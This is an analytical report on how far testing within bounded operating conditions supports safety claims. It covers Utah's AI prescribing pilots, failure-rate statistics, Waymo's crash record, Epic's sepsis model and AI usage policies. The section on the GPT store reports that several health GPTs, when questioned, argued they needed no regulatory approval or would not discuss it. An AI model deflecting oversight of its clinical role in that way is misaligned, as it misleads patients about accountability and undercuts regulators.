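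Nolla Health's one-year pilot, which ends in October 2027, goes further by letting an AI diagnose acne and issue a first prescription. To compensate, the pilot has a narrower boundary. It accepts only adults who are not pregnant and do not have severe acne, and the AI can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. Reviews then drop to weekly checks of a sample. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. Utah describes stricter rules, under which two independent physicians approve each early prescription and oversight does not loosen if the AI misses even one of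 its automatic exclusions.

Utah can also reduce a tool's independence. A severe adverse event in one of these newer pilots must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, after which humans must again review every prescription in advance. The state also requires companies to treat a handover to a physician as the tool working correctly, and writes the agreements so that companies gain nothing from fewer handovers. These terms are a fair attempt to make the tools refer cases to physicians when they should.

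The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" as the pilots advance. Supervision of a newly qualified doctor also becomes episodic, but she carries her own liability. In Utah, a licensed physician's name goes on every AI prescription and patients can still sue, but under the Doctronic agreement the licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber. That seems fair to a physician who never saw the patient, but it also gives the physician less reason than usual to worry about the prescription.

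Utah officials say that an agreement does not license AI companies to practise a profession. But Eric Bressman, who co-wrote the licensing proposal, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device that needed FDA review.

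### Doctors in the GPT store

Most AI systems that act as clinicians have no such agreement. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2024 search of OpenAI's store of GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that members of the public customise and share. The search found 1,055 GPTs with a health purpose, which had been used in more than 360,000 conversations in total. Of these, 624 had a professional title such as therapist, doctor or nurse in their name or description. None had approval as a medical device in the United States, the European Union or Australia.

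The researchers judged the GPTs by their names and descriptions, not their conversations, so they did not show that any GPT gave bad advice or gradually took on a clinical role during a chat. Some may have been useful and outside regulators' authority. But many countries restrict who may use the title of doctor, because patients rely on it as evidence of training and accountability, while anyone could give a GPT that title in a few minutes. When the researchers questioned the ten most popular GPTs, seven argued that they did not need regulatory approval, and two, including a "Therapist" with more than 200,000 conversations, would not discuss it.

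Chu and colleagues also came across Doctronic, which then advertised itself as a "private and personal AI-powered doctor". Its agreement with Utah covers prescription renewals and explicitly excludes everything else on the company's website. A patient whose question falls outside the renewal tool's limits can ask the company's free chatbot, which doesn't have those limits.

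## How much testing does an envelope save?

Utah lets physicians stop approving an AI's prescription renewals in advance once they have checked 250 for a given group of drugs. If none of those 250 went seriously wrong, one could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1.2 percent of renewals in that group would.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that each use of a system fails with probability p, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees n clean uses can rule out any p that would have made such a run less than 5 percent likely. The borderline case is:

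(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Likewise, n trials without a failure show that the rate is below about 3/n. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate could be zero. One failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to about 6.3/p.

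California's mileage rule for driverless cars looks modest by this standard. A company that completes both 50,000-mile phases without an injury crash has shown only that its rate is below 30 per million miles. Human drivers on the streets that Waymo serves have fewer than four injury crashes per million miles. Testing over that distance can reveal a bad system, but it is too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

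### Deaths on the road and in the air

The US road death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles without one would be enough for the same test.

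Testing an airliner against its target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that just meets it still has about a one-in-ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

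*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers ways to establish reliability with less testing. One is to extrapolate from the bugs testers have already fixed, since a program's failure rate tends to fall with each fix. But the remaining bugs are the rare ones, and for one program testers would have had to find a last bug that would take about 340,000 years to show up.

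Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of three will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Human programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places, as do two copies of one AI model.

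Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software. Littlewood and Strigini largely agreed, writing that "no solution exists, at present" for validating ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. Aviation authorities approve flight software anyway, mainly by checking how carefully developers wrote and verified it, which is sensible but does not measure a failure rate.

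Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their message still held, although cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, they expected doubt to shift to the test itself, including whether the checker recognises a wrong answer. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

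The 2011 point fits chat assistants well. A developer with simulated users can run 3 million test chats far sooner than a car company can drive 3 million miles, and if the tests find no failures, that is enough for a bound of one failure in a million. The chats also have to be graded, and if the grader catches only half of the serious failures, the bound doubles. If the developer generated 100,000 chats by lightly rewording 500 prompts, the evidence may be worth closer to 500 trials, and 500 clean trials support a bound no tighter than 0.6 percent.

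### When the mix of uses changes

A long clean test can still mislead if real users bring a different mix of problems. The mix in actual use, or operational profile, enters the failure rate as a set of weights:

overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Here wᵢ is the share of use in kind i, and fᵢ is the failure rate for that kind. The zero-failure bound applies to the overall rate only if each kind makes up the same share of the test chats as of real use.

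Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test chats without a serious failure, and 100 of them are medical emergencies.

| Kind of chat | Test chats | Serious failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical emergency | 100 | 0 | about 3% |
| Everything else | 99,900 | 0 | about 0.003% |
| All chats | 100,000 | 0 | about 0.003% |

The assistant could mishandle 1 percent of emergencies and still have better than a one-in-three chance of passing this test, because the test included so few. This hardly affects the overall failure rate while emergencies are one chat in a thousand. But if a hospital puts the assistant on its website and emergencies become a tenth of use, the bound on the overall rate rises to about 0.1 × 3% = 0.3%, roughly a hundred times higher, even though the model is the same and nobody has misused it.

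The developer could run 100,000 emergency chats, then do the same for questions about custody disputes, drug interactions and electrical wiring. To show with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p for any mix of k kinds of use, a developer needs 3/p trials of each kind without a failure, or 3k/p in total. If the mix is known and steady, 3/p trials drawn from it are enough. With 50 kinds of chat and a target of one failure in 10,000, the developer needs 1.5 million chats if the mix is unknown, but only 30,000 if it is known and steady.

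An envelope saves testing mainly by reducing that factor of k. It does not change the 3/p rule, but it removes some kinds of use and helps keep the proportions of the others steady. The saving is never complete, because the mix can still drift inside an envelope. A city may dig up many more streets in summer, and Waymo's clean miles elsewhere did little to show how its cars would handle construction zones. The calculation also assumes that the developer can list the kinds of use. Situations that nobody has listed add a further risk, called the missing mass.

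### A fair comparison

A fixed envelope also determines which human drivers the system should match. Waymo estimates that, on the streets where it operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A company that drove only in Phoenix and compared itself with San Francisco drivers could look more than three times as safe as it was. Kalra and Paddock used the national death rate because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere, and they noted that other forms of automation would need other benchmarks.

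*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles is not enough, because the comparison still depends on the benchmark, the geography and the ODD. When a chat assistant with no envelope answers a question about a rash, the right comparison could be a dermatologist, a web search or no advice at all, depending on who is asking.

Evidence also accumulates while an envelope stays stable. By the end of October 2023, Waymo had 7.1 million driverless miles, which was enough to compare injury rates. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have only one or two serious-injury crashes in that distance, so even a record of none would have proved little about serious injuries.

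### Waymo against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million miles across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its record with that of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
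| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo's serious crashes work out to about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. The company counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that federal regulators require. The human figures come from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures by how much its cars drive in each neighbourhood, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

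The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections are 96 percent less common than human drivers', but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48 percent less common. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains, a type of crash that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of the remaining crashes. Rear-end collisions fell by less, so their share of injury crashes rose from about a sixth for human drivers to nearly half for Waymo. In many of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo, which better software in the Waymo can only partly prevent.

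Waymo has an interest in the results of its own safety analysis, but it publishes its data so that others can rerun the analysis, and researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, have done a separate study with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. The judgments were subjective, but the researchers counted the "maybe" cases against Waymo.

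The results by city show how much the comparison group matters. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. The human figure for San Francisco included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, so the human drivers may have been on easier roads. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher, but that is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

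Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since they have no occupants to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymos in those crashes were empty. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82 percent.

The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo might beat the average without beating a careful, sober person. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. Comparing Waymo with the average shows what would happen if its cars replaced today's driving, while the careful driver is a better standard for how safe a car could be. Few usable figures exist for the miles that sober, attentive people drive. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but Waymo cites research with the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than for people driving recent models.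 Waymo has not been able to adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

More seriously, the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has limited mileage and where California barred its driverless cars in November. It also has no separate figure for deaths, because Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Waymo's 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes a perfect record and a car that stays the same throughout, and Waymo's cars have changed many times.

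### What resets the count

Strictly, a new version of a system is a new system that has had no trials. Even a repair can make a system worse, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm has no upper limit. The only way they could see to gain high confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A developer that replaces its model every two months never runs any one version for long.

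A wider envelope adds kinds of use that may never have been tested. Waymo could not learn from its surface-street miles how its cars would behave on freeways, and Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to cities Waymo has yet to enter. A new group of users instead changes how common and how risky each kind of use is. If a company built a homework assistant for university students and then offers it to 12-year-olds, it may see many more chats about bullying, and the same chat may carry more risk with a child.

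### Carrying evidence over

Starting from zero each time would waste a great deal of information, since a new version usually shares most of its design and training with the old one. Statisticians can give old trials a partial weight, a, between 0 and 1. If neither version has failed, the requirement becomes:

a × n_old + n_new ≥ 3 / p

Suppose the target is one failure in 100,000, and the old version passed 300,000 chats. The new version needs 300,000 chats of its own if a = 0, but only 60,000 if a = 0.8. Insurers use a related method, credibility weighting, to set prices for customers with short records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to driverless cars whose ODD changes.

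Waymo's published comparison pools all its software releases, which in effect sets a to 1. The company defends this by saying that recent miles dominate the total, that studies of other car safety features also pool versions, and that it assesses each release separately before using it. Earlier studies somewhat support pooling. Teoh and colleagues note that these studies put crash rates 64 percent below human drivers' for the Google project that became Waymo and 55 percent below for Waymo itself, close to their own figure of 68 percent, even though the technology and the ODD kept changing. The freeway updates of June are evidence against pooling, because by October the cars were again driving into closed lanes.

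The right value of a depends on assumptions that the old trials cannot test. Both versions must have the same profile of real use, or the developer must know both profiles well enough to reweight the results. Reweighting also assumes that a given kind of chat is equally risky whoever starts it. The update must not have introduced a new kind of failure. The developer should set the value of a before seeing the new results, because it will be tempted to choose whichever value gives the total it needs.

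Rerunning old tests on the new version helps with sudden regressions, and it takes far fewer resources for a chat assistant than for a car. But if the new model answers the first message differently, the user's recorded second message may no longer make sense. The developer therefore needs simulated users who can respond, and they have to be realistic too.

A developer could also point to its record of safe updates, but the zero-failure bound applies to updates too. After ten harmless updates in a row, up to about one update in four could still cause harm.

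## Does bounding the inputs bound the novelty?

Limiting the inputs reduces novelty but may leave a great deal of it inside the boundary. The invented robotaxi service described earlier excludes snow, freeways and thick fog, but its cars can still encounter funeral processions, escaped horses and mattresses that have fallen off trucks. A developer can test a kind of situation only if somebody has thought of it.

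### Combinations inside a boundary

A boundary has to use coarse words, and each word covers many cases. Suppose engineers describe the situations inside an envelope by 20 factors, such as rain, light, road width and the number of pedestrians nearby, and allow each factor only five values. The number of combinations is:

5^20 ≈ 95 trillion

Testing one combination a second would take about three million years.

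Real lists of factors are longer. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik, two engineers who work on driverless-car safety, list factors ranging from road camber and glare to street festivals, wind-blown objects and tankers half full of liquid. They consider the list almost certainly incomplete. They argue that a developer must either handle each combination of factors or exclude it, because events that are unlikely for any one vehicle happen often in a large fleet.

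Testers don't need to try all 95 trillion combinations if each failure depends on at most two factors. Twenty factors make 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 4,750. Each test covers 190 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. In conventional software, most known failures involve only a few factors.

The method works only if the factor that matters is on the list. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign. A driverless car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding up a sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". An engineer might record both scenes as a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign.

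The wording of an operational design domain can also be vague. *ODD-diLLMma*, by Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum, compares the published limits of ten commercial driving systems. General Motors excludes "rain" for its Super Cruise system, comma.ai excludes "heavy rain", and Tesla excludes "rain" for some features and "heavy rain" for the rest. Several of the descriptions exclude "sharp" curves without giving a number. These descriptions are written for drivers, and the companies' engineers may work from more exact ones.

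The researchers then checked 1,500 dashcam images against the published limits of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. A drive-through lane and a hiking trail counted as inside the limits because nothing in them excluded either one. To find likely failures, the researchers ran three versions of openpilot on the same images and looked for cases where the steering angles differed by more than 45 degrees. Of the likely failures they sampled from comma.ai's two datasets, 31 percent in one and 26 percent in the other were inside the limits.

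### The long tail

Many kinds of situation are so rare that a tester is unlikely to meet any particular one, but together they can make up much of the danger. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrated this with two hypothetical cases. In both, a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
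|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds found | All of them, about ten times each | About 1 percent |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Possibly no surprises left | 1.01 million |

In the second case a billion miles of testing improves the car by about 1 percent.

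A developer can estimate which case applies from the test log. The missing mass is the probability that the next situation is of a kind never seen in testing. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953:

missing mass ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

This works because any observation in the log, had it come last, would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log. The share of observations that are the only one of their kind therefore estimates the chance that the next one will be new. In Koopman's second case, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the developer should expect about 99 percent of future surprises to be new. In the first case, almost none would be new.

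How fast the missing mass shrinks depends on how quickly the kinds become rarer. Rank them from commonest to rarest, and suppose that the k-th has frequency C × k^(−s), where C is a constant and s is greater than 1. After n observations, a tester has probably seen every kind with a frequency above 1/n. These are the kinds up to rank K, where:

C × K^(−s) = 1/n, so K = (C × n)^(1/s)

The missing mass is roughly the total frequency of the kinds beyond K:

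missing mass ≈ C × K^(1−s) / (s − 1), which is proportional to n^(−(s−1)/s)

Halving it therefore takes m times as much data, where:

m = 2^(s/(s−1))

Halving the missing mass takes 4 times as much data if s is 2, 8 times as much if s is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as much if s is 1.1. Cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data if s is 2 and 100 billion times as much if s is 1.1. Koopman suspects that driving has a heavy tail, meaning a low s, but he put a question mark after the claim on his slide.

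To work out when to stop looking for new types of driving scenario, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) asked in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* how many samples it would take to see every type, such as lane changes and emergency braking, at least once. They added a hypothetical undiscovered type to a mostly invented list of 45 highway types. If the extra type made up one in 10,000 samples, about 46,600 samples would give a 99 percent chance of having seen every type. If it made up one in 100,000, it would take about 513,000.

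This test rules out unseen types one at a time, so a developer can pass it and still have a sizeable missing mass. Suppose that 1,000 rare types each make up one in 100,000 samples, or 1 percent of driving in total. After 50,000 samples, the developer would have missed about 600 of them, which make up 0.6 percent of driving. The developer could estimate this from the log, since about 300 types would appear exactly once, and 300 / 50,000 is also 0.6 percent.

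Both methods assume that the tester samples from the driving the car will do. Hauer and colleagues point out that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to turn up the scenarios found in mountains. Both methods also depend on how the tester defines a kind. A tester who uses kinds as broad as "driving in rain" sees them all within a few weeks. But if every arrangement of cars and puddles is its own kind, nearly every observation is new and the estimate approaches 100 percent. In a useful grouping, the system handles all members of a kind alike, but nobody knows that grouping in advance for a learned model.

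### Features the boundary does not mention

People describe a road by its weather, signs and traffic, while a learned model responds to whatever patterns helped it during training. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, show an image detector labelling a piece of street art on a building as a bus. They argue that the limits people write for a model differ fundamentally from those within which it works, and that tightening the written limits may give false confidence.

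Koopman's team found a similar mismatch in an early detector that had trouble recognising people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently not trained it in rain or around construction sites, where people wear yellow. They might have specified its limits as "daylight, pedestrians present", and would not have thought to include clothing colour.

Adversarial examples, slightly altered images that can reverse a classifier's answer, are an extreme version of this. In a 2013 experiment that Koopman reproduces, Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph of a bus so that a classifier missed the bus. Any written limit that allows the original photograph also allows the altered one. Such images seldom occur by accident, but they show that a model can respond very differently to two inputs that look nearly identical to a person.

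A model from Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, had the same problem without any attacker. Hundreds of American hospitals used it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version, released in 2018, gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Researchers judge such scores by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

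In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. The hospital was using the model for its stated purpose, on adult inpatients.

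Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he did not consider its definition clinically meaningful.

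Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined what the score had been picking up in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also dropped scores from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids or certain tests. Much of the model's apparent skill evidently came from signs that a doctor was already worried. Scores from early in a stay are also based on less data, which may explain some of the fall.

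Statements of intended use don't cover how early a hospital's doctors tend to order antibiotics, so a hospital could match the stated patients and purpose exactly and still differ from Epic's original hospitals in the way that most affected the model.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It beat the first version at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. The model did worse at the two large referral hospitals, whose patients had more complicated illnesses. They recommend that each hospital validate the model locally,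 which treats every hospital as partly a new environment even after tuning.

### Changes after approval

The situations inside a boundary can change while the boundary stays the same, as happened within weeks when COVID-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model before and after each health system admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9 percent three weeks before that admission to 21 percent three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after its nurses reported too many. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, since hospitals had cancelled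 routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

Slower change tends to do less damage. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, it would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms.

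Change also sets a minimum for the missing mass. Suppose that each month 1 percent of use shifts to kinds of situation that did not exist the month before. Six months after testing ends, about 6 percent of use would be of kinds that did not exist during testing, so no amount of earlier testing could have lowered that figure.

A change can also affect a whole fleet at once. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that a power cut in San Francisco left hundreds of Waymos stalled in December 2025. The cars' area, road types and speed limits had not changed.

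### Situations the system creates

The stalled Waymos also snarled traffic across the city, so they helped create the conditions that other drivers and other Waymos then had to handle. Whenever a system acts repeatedly, its earlier actions influence its later inputs, which makes those inputs hard to limit in advance.

Recorded drives therefore become less useful as tests when the software changes, as recorded chats do. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a car changing lanes into a gap between two others. One version of the software cuts in too close, so the test exposes a fault. A more cautious version never changes lanes in that traffic, so the same recording tests nothing of interest.

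Small mistakes can compound. Suppose that a system imitates an expert and makes an error at any given step with probability ε. If it recovers at once, it makes about ε × T errors over T steps. If its first error takes it into unfamiliar situations, where it keeps making errors until the end, the expected number of bad steps is about:

ε × T² / 2

Suppose a system makes one error per thousand steps, and every step after its first error is also bad. A 100-step task will then contain about five bad steps on average, instead of the 0.1 expected if each error affected only one step. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem for imitation learning in 2010. They later showed that developers can largely avoid this quadratic growth in bad steps with task length by letting the system act during training and having an expert label the situations it gets into. Most systems also recover from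 many of their errors, so this calculation describes a bad case. Still, a developer who has tested only short tasks has little evidence about long ones.

In hospitals, doctors' responses to a model are part of the feedback loop. The 2026 sepsis study notes that alerts may prompt doctors to order more antibiotics and blood cultures. Because those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, the alerts could make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers thought the effect was probably small, because the sites had already used the older alerts and their sepsis rates had not changed.

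### How much of the novelty does harm?

Most novelty is harmless. A Waymo nearly always drives correctly past coats, dogs and parked vans that it has never encountered. The risk from novelty is the missing mass multiplied by the chance that the system mishandles something new. If one trip in 100 includes an unfamiliar kind of situation and the car mishandles one in 10,000 of those, novelty causes one failure per million trips.

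Waymo's record supports this objection. Its low rate of serious crashes reflects every unexpected situation its cars met on surface streets, whether or not an engineer had listed it. A failure count from real use includes rare situations as often as they occur, so no one has to list them first. If many different rare situations together account for much of the risk, the crash rate still holds for those streets, but further fixes will lower it slowly.

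A system is also probably more likely to mishandle something new than something familiar. Koopman thinks human drivers often get through unfamiliar situations by noticing that something feels wrong and slowing down. Learned models tend to be overconfident in such cases. He adds that finding a problem does not guarantee a fix, and cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymos to stop for school buses.

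Another reason for optimism is that learned models can interpolate between examples, as engineers do between tested points on a wing that behaves smoothly. If models couldn't, they would fail on every new photograph. But they interpolate between examples that are close in their learned features, which may not be the ones that look close to a person. Koopman gives the example of a car trained on dry and wet roads. The model may treat a damp road as completely dry, even though damp lies between the two. A frozen road lies outside that range, so the training does little to prepare the model for it.

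ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with hazards that arise when every component works as designed, as when a Waymo detected floodwater and drove on. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For the known hazardous ones, they can change the design or narrow the ODD. They look for unknown ones through methods such as long test drives and randomised simulation, and each one they find joins the known group. They have to shrink the unknown hazardous group until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they do not have to show that the group is empty.

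That is a realistic aim, but the standard leaves gaps for learned models. It has a process for identifying the events that trigger a hazard but no explicit support for managing datasets (Rabe, 2026). More broadly, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the usual terms in industry safety standards focus on specific, already identified hazards and assume a human supervisor, whereas a driverless car operates in an open world.

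### What an input limit buys

Limiting the inputs removes whole kinds of situation, along with all their combinations. Koopman and Fratrik's list is long, but they expect many vehicles to avoid much of it by adopting limited ODDs. A self-parking car that never exceeds 30 km/h will not meet a freeway pile-up, and its low speed gives it more time to stop when it meets something strange.

Limits work best when they fix something the model is sensitive to. The FDA's authorisation for the retinal software IDx-DR names a single camera. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that retinopathy software with a validated sensitivity of 87 percent achieved only 60 to 80 percent in public clinics in northern India, partly because the cameras there took poorer images. Another algorithm worked well with three makes of camera, referring every patient with severe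 disease to a specialist in a study of 4,537 eyes (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*). So a camera limit may be essential for one model and unnecessary for another, and a developer can find out which only by testing the model on several cameras.

Limiting the inputs also makes the remaining novelty measurable. The number of kinds of input that appear only once in a log indicates how much novelty remains if the log comes from the same population as future use, and a stable boundary helps to define that population. A robotaxi company can track this number for one city, compare it with last year's, and delay an expansion if the number has stopped falling.

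Limiting a system's inputs does not enable it to detect novelty within those limits. A monitor that checks rain, speed and location will not flag a worker holding up a loose stop sign. Robotaxi companies rely partly on remote staff for such cases, and Koopman doubts that the service is currently viable without them outside tightly constrained conditions. The car must alert the staff early enough for them to resolve the problem, and they need enough information and control to do so. Ryan and McDermid suggest probing a trained model to map the limits within which it works, then building monitors for those limits as well as the written ones, but they are unsure how feasible this is.

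## What bounds chat assistants and agents today?

Developers of general-purpose AI seldom limit the situations in which it can be used. Most of their limits exclude a particular harm, such as help with building a weapon, and allow everything else. A robotaxi company instead allows its cars to drive only on the streets and in the weather for which it has safety evidence.

### Usage policies and stated uses

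OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, ban weapons development, real money gambling, academic dishonesty, "unsolicited safety testing" and many other uses. Customers can usually tell whether a use breaks these rules, so the list does set a boundary, but that boundary has little to do with test results. OpenAI's reason for banning gambling is not that ChatGPT is bad at it, and people may ask about their leases whether or not ChatGPT understands leases. The company monitors use and can cut off customers who break the rules, but often only after they have broken them.

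The rule on professional advice looks closer to a doctor's scope of practice. According to Practice Source, the October 2025 version banned advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The current version bans "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional. Read literally, it applies to a company selling a ChatGPT-based legal adviser but not to a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease.

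OpenAI also forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in twelve areas, including housing, credit, medicine and migration. This limits what customers can do with an answer, whatever the question was. OpenAI may grant exceptions to some of its bans, and these exceptions are the part of the policy most like an operating envelope because they "apply only to the approved partner, use, and conditions".

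OpenAI used to review every application. The changelog of its usage policy notes in early 2021 that Tweet and Instagram generators were not allowed, and a few weeks later, in March, it records detailed case-by-case requirements. On 25 October 2022 the company stopped making developers wait for approval. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, and three weeks later it released ChatGPT. The old system probably involved little testing, but it required developers to tell OpenAI what each product was for.

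Anthropic's September 2025 policy is similar. Businesses that use its Claude models to advise consumers in areas such as law, health care and insurance must have a qualified professional review the output first, and must disclose that they used AI. Anthropic has no direct way to see whether the professional read the output carefully, or at all.

Some developers also publish the uses they intend. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed "model cards", short documents listing a model's intended and out-of-scope uses. Meta's July 2024 card for Llama 3.1 listed eight supported languages and put others out of scope unless a developer adapted the model for them. Anyone can check whether a use stays within that limit, but Meta couldn't enforce it because people could download the model and run it on their own computers. The longer system cards that accompany today's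 leading models mainly describe strengths and risks. For example, Anthropic presents Claude Opus 5.5 as an improvement in coding, computer use and long professional tasks, but this description doesn't rule out any uses.

### Instructions, refusals and filters

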